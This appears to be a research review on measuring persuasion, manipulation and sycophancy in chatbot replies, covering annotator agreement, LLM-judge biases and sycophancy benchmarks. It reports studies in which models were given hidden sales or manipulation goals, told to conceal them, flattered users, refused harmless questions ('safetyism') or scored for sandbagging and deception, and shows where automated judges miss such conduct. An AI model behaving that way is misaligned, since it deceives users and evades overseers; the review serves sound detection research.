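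*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes which techniques annotators found hardest to detect in parliamentary debates and Telegram posts. To recognise a straw man, readers have to remember what the opponent said. To recognise a red herring or whataboutism, they have to notice that the topic has changed without good reason. To recognise false equivalence, they have to know enough about an issue to see that a balanced-looking comparison is unfair. Deliberate vagueness is hard to spot because the clue is that something is missing. Piskorski and colleagues say that all of these techniques blend into everyday reasoning.

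"Causal oversimplification" is also on their list, and it would be especially hard to apply to chatbot replies. An annotator has to decide whether an explanation has left out causes that matter, but every short explanation leaves out some causes. A baker might find the reply about bread in the fridge oversimplified because it mentions only starch, while most other people would find it helpful.

Difficult techniques can have little effect on an overall agreement score. "Loaded language" appears 1,110 times in the Slavic collection, while "false equivalence" appears only 74 times. In *ProBel*, the three most common of the 23 techniques cover 94.8% of the Arabic texts that contain any propaganda, so a single agreement figure for the whole scheme mostly reflects agreement on those three.

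### How the public sees influence techniques

Annotators usually work from researchers' definitions, but Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked members of the public how they perceive social influence techniques. The researchers compiled 42 techniques from earlier work and dropped two that people in a pilot study found unclear. Then 164 participants in the UK rated the other 40. One of the scales ran from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion).

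Participants agreed fairly well about the extremes, rating presenting logical reasons 1.92 on average and threats 6.60. When the researchers grouped the ratings statistically, 18 techniques belonged mainly to a "persuasion" group and 12 to a "manipulative-coercive" one. The other ten were much less clear. They included emotional pleas, promises of rewards and appeals to social norms, and fitted both groups about equally well.

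Individual ratings also varied a lot around the averages. Over a third of the ratings for "present logical reasons" fell into the manipulative-coercive group, even though it had the lowest average of any technique. This may be partly because the grouping was also based on how obvious the speaker's intentions were, and participants generally thought manipulative and coercive techniques were *more* obvious. They thought friendliness and humour hid the speaker's intentions far more than threats did. This is nearly the opposite of the philosophical view that manipulation is hidden influence, so an annotator who relied on intuition might label a friendly reply quite differently from one who followed that definition.

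Participants in this study rated descriptions of techniques, not conversations, so nobody could have overlooked a passage. But they may have had different situations in mind. The instructions described someone trying to get them to do something they might not want to do, such as giving away money, working for free or stealing from an employer. Logical reasons for working unpaid seem different from logical reasons for theft. The instructions also said that the speaker was trying to convince them, so the ratings can't show whether people see influence in ordinary explanations.

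In a smaller exercise in the same paper, two members of the team tried out their list of labels on 12 transcripts and agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. One transcript came from a set of conversations they had chosen as examples without persuasion. They could label it too, and took this as a sign that their list was broad enough. It might equally mean that the labels don't distinguish influence from ordinary talk. This is only one conversation, but it shows how two annotators can agree closely while applying influence labels to a text that isn't supposed to contain any persuasion.

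### Annotator error and real ambiguity

Low agreement could mean that annotators make mistakes, or that some texts don't have a single correct label.

The 2019 news articles provide some evidence that annotators made mistakes. Requiring the technique to match reduced gamma by only 0.06, so when two annotators marked the same passage, they usually gave it the same label. They mostly disagreed about whether a passage should be marked at all. Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that one annotator had typically missed something the other had seen. In the meetings, the teams kept 5,921 of the 11,122 instances that only one person had marked, and these made up about four-fifths of the 7,485 instances in the finished collection.

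This doesn't rule out ambiguity. The teams also rejected nearly half of the instances that only one person had marked. They kept between 31% and 70% of these instances, depending on who had marked them, which suggests that annotators had different thresholds for what counts as propaganda. Someone who accepts a passage after a colleague points it out may have overlooked it or thought it was borderline.

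Consolidation can also hide ambiguity. The team that labelled the English memes discussed different interpretations and then recorded the techniques that fitted the most likely one. They could drop a label that all the annotators had agreed on.

A scheme based on intent provides evidence for ambiguity. In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026) had annotators describe in their own words the aim of each of 300 tweets about the war in Ukraine, then turned the descriptions into categories such as "shift blame" and "confuse and distract". Annotators who applied these categories to propaganda tweets reached a kappa of 0.309, compared with 0.594 for a simpler scheme based on rhetorical techniques.

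Stähelin and colleagues say that annotators often disagreed because several intentions were plausible at once, not because the guidelines were unclear. For one tweet, three people chose "delegitimise", two chose "shift blame" and two chose "distort reality". A tweet can do all three, so they may all have read it correctly. If two annotators see the same two equally prominent intentions in a tweet and each has to pick one, they will disagree half the time.

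Some of the gap between 0.309 and 0.594, however, could have nothing to do with the difference between intent and technique. Annotators applied the two schemes to different propaganda tweets. The simpler scheme also comes from a project in which an LLM suggested labels for people to check, and annotators who start from the same suggestions tend to agree more.

Both explanations are probably right for different judgements. An annotator can overlook a loaded word, but will usually recognise it once someone points it out. Deciding what a tweet is meant to achieve often requires information that the tweet doesn't contain, as with the statin explanation that informs Ana but persuades Ben. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to label the same texts again a few weeks later. Careless mistakes should mostly change, while differences in interpretation should persist. Researchers could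 also show annotators the preceding messages and see whether agreement improves.

How researchers should handle disagreement depends on which explanation is right. Random mistakes weaken the correlation between labels and other measures, such as belief change, but averaging labels from more annotators reduces this effect. If two annotators use a yes-or-no label equally often, kappa equals the correlation between their labels. At a kappa of 0.40, one annotator's labels could correlate at most about 0.63 with another measure, and the average of two annotators' labels at most about 0.76.

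If a text is ambiguous, extra annotators give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but they don't reveal a correct answer. A judge that chose "shift blame" for the tweet above would be marked wrong against the majority label, even though two of the seven annotators also chose it. Researchers could report how many annotators chose each label instead of settling on one. They should also report how much the share of flagged texts varies between annotators, because if annotators have different thresholds, the headline rate depends partly on who did the labelling.

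## Reliability and bias of LLM judges

LLM judges, like human annotators, differ in how readily they flag a text. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) gave ten language models the same replies and instructions. The most lenient model flagged 3% of the replies that were supposed to contain no manipulation, and the strictest flagged 90%. Most audits use a single judge, so the rates they report may depend heavily on which model the researchers picked.

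### Where judges match experts

LLM judges do about as well as experts at some related tasks. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, three LLMs and a group of crowdworkers rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions, such as how much the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

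The median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for close ratings, was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. The comparison slightly favors the model because its ratings were compared with the median of the three experts' ratings, which contains less random error than one expert's. But the crowdworkers' ratings were also compared with that median, and they agreed with it less than the model's did.

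The differences between questions matter more for technique coding. Experts agreed well on features with clear signs in the text, such as practical advice (0.77) and attempts to explore the other person's experiences (0.76), but much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29). The model tended to agree with the experts where they agreed with each other. Kumar and colleagues point out that a transcript doesn't show intentions, so annotators who have to judge them are partly guessing. An LLM judge can therefore probably identify compliments quite reliably, but it may be much worse at telling which ones are meant to make someone easier to persuade.

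### Consistent judges can be wrong

Researchers often check a judge by running it again and comparing the answers. This can reveal random errors but not systematic ones, because a judge that mistakes every explanation for persuasion will probably do the same on the second run.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on about 541,000 judgements, mostly about which of two answers was better. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should have chosen each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, yet its test-retest reliability was 0.992, where 1 means the same verdicts on every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in the 99.96% audit, favoured one position 62.5% of the time and had a reliability of 0.988. Position bias can't affect an audit that labels replies one at a time, but such an audit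 could have other systematic biases that rerunning the judge wouldn't reveal.

Raw agreement with people can also mislead. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to that. If people and judges used the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so the judges may have been bad at recognising ties. A persuasion judge could similarly look accurate if researchers tested it only on replies that contain a technique.

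A judge's good performance on one task is also weak evidence that it will do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on a benchmark whose questions have objectively correct answers. Encouragingly, none of the judges showed much preference for longer answers, but longer replies would still tend to receive more technique labels.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses small edits to texts to test whether LLM judges respond to changes in a claim and ignore changes in style. The judges scored 0.945 on the paper's measure for ignoring style changes, but only 0.319 for responding to changes in the claim. They tended to notice when a claim was broadened to cover more cases, but largely missed it when a claim was stated more firmly. A persuasion judge should notice if a chatbot's advice changes from "this may help you sleep" to "this will help you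 sleep".

### Instructions that presuppose manipulation

A judge's instructions can encourage it to find what the researchers are looking for. In *CogManip*, GPT-4o rated conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. *CogManip* instructed it to identify as many strategies as possible in each turn and added, "Do not give 0 lightly!" The instructions included "one extra empathetic sentence" as an example of subtle manipulation.

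The judge should count such a sentence only if the model's written reasoning shows that it planned a strategy. But the researchers gave every model a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it to write down how it would achieve the objective. The reasoning would therefore nearly always contain a plan, even when the reply was harmless.

Some results suggest that the judge scored caution as manipulation. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and for making users dependent fell, as they should have, but its scores for four other strategies rose. One was "strategic sandbagging", which includes hiding a preference behind apparent neutrality. A model told to be neutral will sound neutral, and a judge looking for manipulation could score this as hiding a preference. *CogManip* suggests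 that the increases may reflect more cautious wording rather than clearly harmful manipulation. If so, the labels partly measure caution. This could also affect the main results, where strategic sandbagging and tactical deception, another strategy whose score rose, were among the three highest-scoring strategies.

To check the LLM judge, the researchers had people score 1,680 conversations. The human and LLM totals correlated at 0.459, which the paper calls strong evidence of consistency. That seems generous, since one set of scores accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the other. Noise in the human scores could explain some of the rest.

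The choice of conversations limits the check further. The researchers ranked samples by how many strategies the judge had found and used the ranking to select 60 scenarios from each of five categories. If they favoured samples with many strategies, people mostly saw conversations that the judge had already flagged as manipulative. The researchers say their selection covered different intensities, but it could not have included ordinary conversations, because every assistant had a hidden objective.

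The check can therefore show whether people and the judge agree about which conversations are *more* manipulative, but not how often the judge would find manipulation in a benign answer about storing bread. To measure that, people would also have to score conversations without a hidden objective, including some that the judge rated highly and some that it rated zero. The annotators in *CogManip* also used the same strategy definitions as the judge, so they could have agreed with it that a sentence was manipulative when someone without those definitions would find it merely kind.

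### Ten kinds of hidden intention

Srivastav and colleagues did include many clean replies in their test. They wanted to know whether judges can detect "hidden intentions", meaning covert agendas that could steer what users believe or do, and they defined ten categories:

- strategic vagueness, such as hedging to avoid a clear answer
- authority bias, such as claiming to be a pharmacist
- "safetyism", or refusing legitimate questions
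- simulated consensus, such as inventing agreement among experts
- unsafe coding practices
- commercial manipulation
- political manipulation
- selective personalisation, or mirroring the user's beliefs
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation and bias

They then instructed two small models to behave in these ways on certain topics only. In one setting, for example, the model refused harmless questions about pizza but answered other questions normally. In another, it promoted Mercedes whenever someone asked about cars. This produced 4,000 replies, about half of them with a hidden intention.

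The judges read each reply under two conditions. In one, their instructions described the category to look for. In the other, they had to decide whether the reply contained hidden intentions of any kind, with only general hints such as vague phrasing or an unjustified air of authority. The table shows the average error rates for five of the judges, including GPT-5.4, which the researchers added to the original ten.

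| Judge | Clean replies flagged, category given | Clean replies flagged, no category | Hidden intentions missed, category given | Hidden intentions missed, no category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 44% | 90% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 66% | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 19% | 12% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 3% | 22% | 52% |

When the judges weren't given a category to look for, Claude Opus 4 flagged 66% of the clean replies. o3 flagged only 3% but missed more than half of the hidden intentions. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because a reply that was clean in one category could have had a different fault. But both judges were given the same replies, so this can't explain why their rates differed so much. An auditor measuring replies like the clean ones here would therefore get very different rates depending on which of the two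 judges they used.

Saturation is even clearer with Gemma3-12B. For political manipulation and selective personalisation, it flagged every reply, whether or not the reply had a hidden intention.

Giving the judges more information helped them catch more hidden intentions but also produced more false alarms. When the instructions listed all ten definitions, GPT-4.1 missed 9% of hidden intentions instead of 20%, but the share of clean replies it flagged rose from 19% to 29%. That share rose from 10% to 21% for GPT-5.4 and from 3% to 13% for o3. Each definition may give the judge another reason to flag a reply. If so, a list of 40 techniques could make the problem worse.

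False alarms are a bigger problem when hidden intentions are rare. If 1% of replies contained one, the rates without a category imply that only about one in 70 of Claude Opus 4's flags would be correct, and about one in seven of o3's. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that auditors can't yet reliably detect covert influence when it is this rare, and that this makes legal bans on manipulative AI hard to enforce.

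One of their examples may be too pessimistic. In the balanced test, 82% of GPT-4.1's safetyism flags were correct, but their formula predicts that only about 18% would be correct if the true rate were 5%. That calculation uses GPT-4.1's false positive rate of 24% on the clean replies. However, when people checked 40 replies from this category, half of them supposedly clean, they disagreed with the intended label on five. If all five were supposedly clean replies, even a perfect judge would appear to have a false positive rate of 25%. All ten of the original judges had false positive rates between 17% and 29% in this category, which also suggests that some labels may be wrong. Researchers who want to show that a judge rarely raises false alarms therefore need very accurate reference labels.

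### Telling manipulation from rational persuasion

Judges also have trouble telling safe persuasive texts from unsafe ones. *SafePersuasion* (Kong, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used 1,887 short comments from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's views. Two researchers classified 1,165 comments as rational persuasion and 722 as manipulation. Rational persuasion included logical arguments, evidence, personal stories and thought-provoking questions. Manipulation included stirring up fear or guilt, setting "us" against "them" and appealing to authority or social norms.

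With definitions but no examples, GPT-4.1 classified 73% of the comments correctly, Claude 3.5 Haiku 66% and a small Llama model 58%. Labelling every comment rational would have been correct 62% of the time, which is better than the Llama model and only four percentage points below Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models also labelled comments manipulative too often. The reported figures imply that GPT-4.1 mislabelled about 31% of the rational comments as manipulative, and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 49%.

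Adding two examples of each kind to the instructions made Claude 3.5 Haiku much stricter about what it labelled manipulation. It mislabelled only about 18% of the rational comments, but the share of manipulative comments it caught fell from 90% to 59%. Examples can therefore change a judge's threshold as well as its accuracy. This raises a concern about the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, because every example in its instructions contained a technique. Kong and colleagues didn't test one-sided examples, but these could plausibly lead a judge to find a technique every time.

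Their dataset can't show how judges treat ordinary explanation because they used two LLMs to filter out unpersuasive comments, then removed about 110 more that were unpersuasive or hard to interpret. The judges also had to choose between rational persuasion and manipulation, with no "neither" option. One of the prompts in *Unknown Unknowns* has a similar gap. It is meant to detect emotional manipulation through a yes-or-no question about whether a reply is emotionally supportive, but some replies, such as an explanation of why bread goes stale, are neither supportive nor manipulative.

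### Judging one's own output

Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, which found that LLM evaluators recognise and favour their own output. It is unclear how this would affect a technique count, because a judge might overlook manipulation that resembles its own style or be particularly good at spotting techniques it often uses.

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the model that wrote the text. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* used three separate model families to write, check and judge its texts. The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues didn't take this precaution for Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies, and in *CogManip*, GPT-4o judged conversations in which it had also played the user.

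That judge also rated how well the simulated user resisted manipulation. Across models and types of scenario, resistance correlated at −0.89 with the total manipulation score. This is weak evidence that the strategies worked, because the same judge gave both scores in the same response, and rating a conversation as manipulative may have made it more likely to rate the user's resistance as low.

### Trained detectors and zero-shot judges

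Researchers can train a detector on labelled examples instead of relying on instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, compared the two approaches in a study of customer-service chatbots. In one case, a customer who is very short of money asks an airline's chatbot to help them choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The researchers first checked which option each model recommended when it had no sales goal, then told it to promote the other one. They also wrote matched messages in which the customer said money was not an issue. Fifteen models wrote 619,600 replies about 540 decisions.

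A reply counted as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option, decide immediately or stop asking other people. Expressing sympathy or explaining the costs didn't count. In the hardest task, every reply pushed the promoted option, and the detector had to pick out the exploitative ones.

Half of the replies in this test were exploitative, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three small LLMs working from instructions alone ("zero-shot" judges) got 52% to 53% right, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash got about 62%. The most accurate trained detector was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model trained on 5,252 labelled replies. It got 79% right using the reply alone and 83% using both the reply and the customer's message.

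Two larger LLM judges had produced the labels, so these results don't show that LLM judges are incapable of the task. Those judges were told which option the company wanted to sell, and they checked each reply sentence by sentence. Jiang and colleagues kept only the labels on which both judges agreed. Two people also labelled a sample, and where they agreed with each other, the kept labels matched theirs 96% of the time. Better instructions and more context might therefore close much of the gap. The trained detectors may also have learned some quirks of the judges that labelled their examples.

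One experiment shows how much the user's message can matter. The researchers reversed what customers had said about their situation, left the replies unchanged, and had the judges label them again. The label changed for 4,226 replies. These cases resemble the statin explanation given to Ana and Ben. A detector given only the reply did no better than chance, while DeBERTa got 96% right when given both messages.

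Detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't seen in training. When the researchers left one kind out of the training data, the detectors scored 73% at ranking exploitative replies above others (chance is 50%), compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering every kind. Detectors also missed more exploitation when customers had disclosed a vulnerability than when they had said the opposite, possibly because comforting someone and exploiting their distress can involve many of the same words.

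Detecting whether a company had given the chatbot a hidden goal was even harder. When the chatbot had instructions to conceal its goal, detectors trained on openly promotional replies scored only 53% to 61% on the same scale. Two people who classified 50 such replies got 56% and 66% right. After the researchers added concealed goals to the training data, the score on models that the detectors hadn't seen in training rose from 53% to 84%. The text evidently contained some clues, but the detectors could learn them only because the researchers knew which chatbots had a goal.

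### Minimum validation for a technique count

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone relies on an LLM judge: correcting agreement for chance, swapping the order of the answers, running the judge at least three times, using at least two different kinds of benchmark, and checking very consistent judges for position bias. The advice on chance correction, repeated runs and varied benchmarks also applies to technique coding. But a judge could pass all five checks and still misclassify explanation as persuasion.

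To detect that mistake, researchers need to include benign explanations among the test items. These should resemble the audited replies in topic, length and style, because a judge might pass over a dry encyclopedia entry but flag a friendly chatbot answer with the same content. Researchers also need enough of them. If a judge flags none of 60 benign explanations, its false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%. If it flags none of 300, the rate is probably below 1%.

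Annotators should decide which explanations are benign without using the technique list. They should instead consider what the user is being asked to accept and whether the user had doubted it, so that their labels test the list as well as the judge. If they follow a list that counts any step-by-step explanation as "logical appeal", they will give that label to an explanation of why bread goes stale, and a judge that does the same will look accurate.

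A few other checks would cover the remaining problems:

- **Random samples.** People should label replies drawn at random from the audit, including some that the judge left unflagged.
- **Matched pairs.** The test should include identical replies to users with and without doubts, and replies from the same model with and without an instruction to persuade.
- **Separate error rates.** Researchers should report false alarms and missed cases for each label and each audited model, since an average can hide large differences.
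- **Different instructions.** They should reword the judge's prompt, add examples that deserve no label and see how much the results change.
- **A second judge.** It should come from a model family outside the audit. Researchers should also check whether the two judges tend to make the same mistakes, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) does in its assessment of judges.

Researchers shouldn't call the result a rate of persuasion if the judge flags benign explanations about as often as it flags the audited replies. If reasonable changes to the judge or its instructions move the flag rate from 3% to 66%, researchers should report the whole range.

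## Tests that separate sycophancy from ordinary agreement and warmth

A chatbot that agrees with a user may be flattering them, or the user may be right. For example, the remark about smoking deaths that Poungpeth and colleagues used to illustrate "confirmation bias" was true. Comforting replies can also be confused with fawning ones because the two may share many words. Researchers who measure sycophancy have had to deal with this problem, and some of their controls could also work for persuasion coding.

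Studies of sycophancy measure it in very different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several measures, including agreeing with false claims, taking the user's side in a personal conflict and failing to question how a user describes a situation. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) criticises most studies for reducing sycophancy to surface behaviour such as excessive agreement. Researchers need some standard for how much agreement is right before they can call it excessive.

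### Questions with a known answer

Sycophancy is easiest to separate from ordinary agreement when a question has a correct answer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used arithmetic and simple facts in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They call it sycophantic agreement when the model agrees with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine agreement when the user believes it is 6. The two replies have the same form, so an annotator must know the answer to tell them apart.

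A wrong answer alone doesn't show sycophancy, because a model that answers 5 may simply be bad at subtraction. The researchers first asked each question without any opinion from the user. They kept a question only if the model gave the right answer in at least 80% of 50 attempts and assigned it at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer. If the model then gave a wrong answer after the user gave an opinion, ignorance was an unlikely explanation.

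Praise has no correct answer to check against. Calling someone brilliant for working out 18 − 12 might be fair if they are five years old. To avoid this problem, Vennemeyer and colleagues introduced the user as a mathematics professor, who clearly doesn't deserve praise for subtraction. That works in an experiment but doesn't help an annotator decide when praise for an ordinary user is excessive.

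Their follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), judges praise against the quality of the user's contribution and their expected ability. By this standard, GPT-5.4 gave sycophantic praise in 53.9% of moral reasoning tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7%. Excessive praise was most common in tasks that call for social interpretation, where people are also most likely to disagree about how good a contribution was. The rates therefore depend on a more debatable standard than the arithmetic does.

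Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested whether sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise are separate inside the model. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. To get a "direction" for each behaviour, the researchers subtracted the average activations for replies without it from the average for replies with it. Using early layers of one Llama model, they identified only 58% of sycophantic agreements and mistook nearly all the others for genuine agreement. The share identified rose to 93% when they used late layers.

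They then added a direction to the activations while the model was answering. If a single mechanism produced all three behaviours, strengthening one should have strengthened the others. In the largest Qwen model they steered, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged across layers, and changed the other two behaviours by at most 1.0 point. The separation was weaker elsewhere. In a Llama model, steering that changed praise by 38.8 points also changed another behaviour by 7.9 points.

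The direction for sycophantic agreement seems to represent more than saying something false, although every sycophantic reply in the data was false. If it represented only falsehood, pushing the model along it should also have made the model contradict users who were right, but genuine agreement hardly changed. The evidence for praise is weaker because the researchers measured it by making the model complete the phrase "you are", and the more natural conversations they used as a further check contained no benchmark for flattery.

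If these behaviours are separate, adding them up can hide which one changed. A model could stop flattering people but still accept their mistakes, and a total that counts both compliments and agreement might show a clear improvement.

### When the wording of the test changes the score

A test's wording can affect its results even when the correct answer is known. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, measures how often a model gives in when a user objects. It reported that models gave in more often when the objection came before their answer than after it, at least on mathematics questions (61.75% against 56.52%), and attributed the difference to timing.

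Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed another difference between the two kinds of objection. The earlier one named a particular answer, while the later one, in its mildest form, only said that the model was wrong and asked if it was sure. They added a later objection that names an answer, which let them measure the effect of each difference separately. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised or lowered the share of replies that matched the user's answer.

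| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting earlier, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer mattered in all five cases, and the effect of timing reversed in three of them. Both versions of SycEval's stronger objections name an answer, and the effect of naming almost disappeared there, as expected if naming was responsible.

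Some of the naming effect is expected, because a model is unlikely to adopt an answer that nobody has mentioned. Some of it is also helpful. Naming an answer raised the share of right answers that Qwen2.5-3B abandoned from 18.5% to 43.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 12.1% to 77.8%. SycEval calls the second kind of change "progressive" sycophancy, although accepting a correct answer is often good sense. A score that combines both kinds of change doesn't distinguish giving in from learning.

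Results also varied with the position of an instruction to answer briefly, which researchers add to make replies easy to grade. On the same 36 questions, moving the instruction from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, though the wording also changed slightly. When Gupta and colleagues moved an identical sentence in the free-text version, Llama abandoned right answers less often (42.8% instead of 54.7%), while Qwen3-4B's overall rate barely changed. A comparison of two models could therefore depend on where the researcher put one sentence.

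All of these models were small, and the study covers only one benchmark, so the size of the effects may differ for larger models or other benchmarks. But the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues has the same kind of flaw, since only the persuasive instructions called the model an expert. It lacks a condition that calls the model an expert without instructing it to persuade.

### Scales for questions without a right answer

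People often ask chatbots about quarrels or moral dilemmas, where nobody can look up whether the user is right. For these conversations, Rehani and colleagues developed a questionnaire about how the chatbot comes across. They began with 30 statements and tested them on three samples totalling 877 people, each of whom read one conversation. Eight statements survived, in three groups:

- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, didn't disagree with their points and didn't question their assumptions.
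- **Obsequiousness:** it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- **Excitement:** it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage with the user.

The scale easily separated chatbots told to flatter from chatbots told to challenge, by 2.32 standard deviations in one study and 1.57 in the next.

However, a chatbot that agrees with a user for good reasons would score high on "uncritical agreement", because none of the three statements covers whether the agreement was justified. The researchers also dropped their statements about sincerity, which gave erratic results in the statistical analysis. Insincerity is central to several of the dictionary definitions they started from, so the finished scale may omit part of the concept.

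Rehani and colleagues conclude that the three groups share an underlying quality of sycophancy. The groups probably correlate partly because the experiment instructed the same chatbots both to agree and to flatter. In the study with the larger difference, these instructions alone would produce a correlation of about 0.50 between uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, even if the two were unrelated among chatbots with the same instructions. The observed correlation was 0.61. The effect of the instructions makes it easier to reconcile the scale with the evidence that agreement and praise are separate inside models.

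The scale also overlaps with warmth. Total scores correlated with perceived empathy at 0.32 and 0.24 in the two studies. The correlation was strongest for excitement (0.45 in both) and near zero for obsequiousness (0.09 and −0.06). Rehani and colleagues suggest that the warmth people want from AI may be what makes it sycophantic. A less troubling explanation is that two of the eight statements describe enthusiasm, which kind people often show without being sycophantic. Researchers could test this by having people rate a chatbot that is enthusiastic but willing to disagree.

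When three LLMs rated all 838 conversations, they separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply, by 4.47 to 5.09 standard deviations. Rehani and colleagues take this as a sign that LLMs can do the job of human raters. But people rated the flattering and challenging chatbots similarly for excitement (3.93 and 3.51 on a five-point scale), whereas the LLMs rated them about two points apart. People rated only a small selection of the conversations, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy. The LLMs may have formed one overall impression and applied it to every statement. One LLM also gave the flattering chatbots an average of 4.98 out of 5 for obsequiousness, which leaves almost no room to distinguish a little flattery from a lot.

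In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) used an LLM to write five levels of reply to people in conflicts: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. An affirmative reply is polite, mildly warm and supportive within limits. About 1,000 people rated the replies on six statements, including one about whether the assistant was siding with them just to please them.

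Ratings of sycophancy rose with each level, especially steeply from affirmative to sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or affirmative replies and fell for sycophantic ones. Perceived warmth mostly peaked at the affirmative level, although in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for the most extreme flattery. These results are better evidence than a comparison of two extremes, because they show that people distinguished moderate from excessive support.

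A scale that works on replies written to order may not work on ordinary ones. Given the averages and spreads in the first of the two studies by Rehani and colleagues, a cut-off of 3.4 would classify about 88% of individual ratings correctly. But a warm chatbot that agreed with its users for good reasons could plausibly average 3.4, and about half of its ratings would then be classified as sycophantic.

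Yu and Rau later collected ordinary replies from ten current models to 20 real conflicts. Three models averaged above 4.30 on the seven-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. But only LLMs rated these replies, and nobody established who was in the right in each conflict. A high score could mean that a model validated people too readily, or that it agreed with people who had been treated badly.

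One of their six statements is that the assistant would have agreed even if the user's actions were clearly wrong. Researchers can test this by changing the story so that the user is clearly wrong and asking the model again, instead of guessing from a single reply.

### Changing who is asking

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students, then asked models the same personal advice questions with and without that history. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave overly agreeable answers 45% more often when it had a memory profile of the user.

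The models also received made-up conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable with these, compared with 25% with the user's real conversations. This control suggests that much of Llama's increase may have come from having any long conversation in the prompt, rather than from knowledge of the user.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to invest some money. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, chatted with an ordinary chatbot, or chatted with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

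The researchers listed arguments for each side of every decision and had an LLM record which ones the chatbot raised in each of 10,019 conversations. The ordinary chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the person's leaning. The measure compares how often the *same* argument comes up for people leaning in opposite directions, so it doesn't require a right answer, and the difference can't arise just because one side has better arguments. The difference was still 23.4 points in first replies to standard opening messages, where people's own messages couldn't have steered the conversation.

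Four research assistants checked a sample of 160 conversations. The LLM agreed with them on 79.0% of judgements about whether the chatbot had raised an argument, while the assistants agreed with each other on 72.9%. Corrected for chance, agreement (kappa) was roughly 0.5 between the LLM and the assistants and 0.4 among the assistants. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the LLM identified arguments more accurately than people did. The agreement rates are consistent with this, but the study had no independent record of the correct labels.

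Flattery was much harder to judge. Two people's ratings of it correlated at only 0.22, compared with 0.42 for their ratings of how far the chatbot agreed with the user. The LLM also rated the ordinary chatbot as much more agreeable than people did, with a score of 7.5 out of 9 compared with their 5.8. Both scores are above the neutral point of 5, but an audit that counted replies scoring 7 or more would probably get very different rates from the two kinds of rater. People and the LLM both rated the chatbot with the extra instructions as more flattering and more agreeable.

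### What sycophancy did to decisions

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, chatting with the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, about a fifth of the gap between those who decided alone. If sycophantic advice simply reinforced what people already thought, the two groups should have ended up further apart, as 82.3% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected. Chatting also made people's answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

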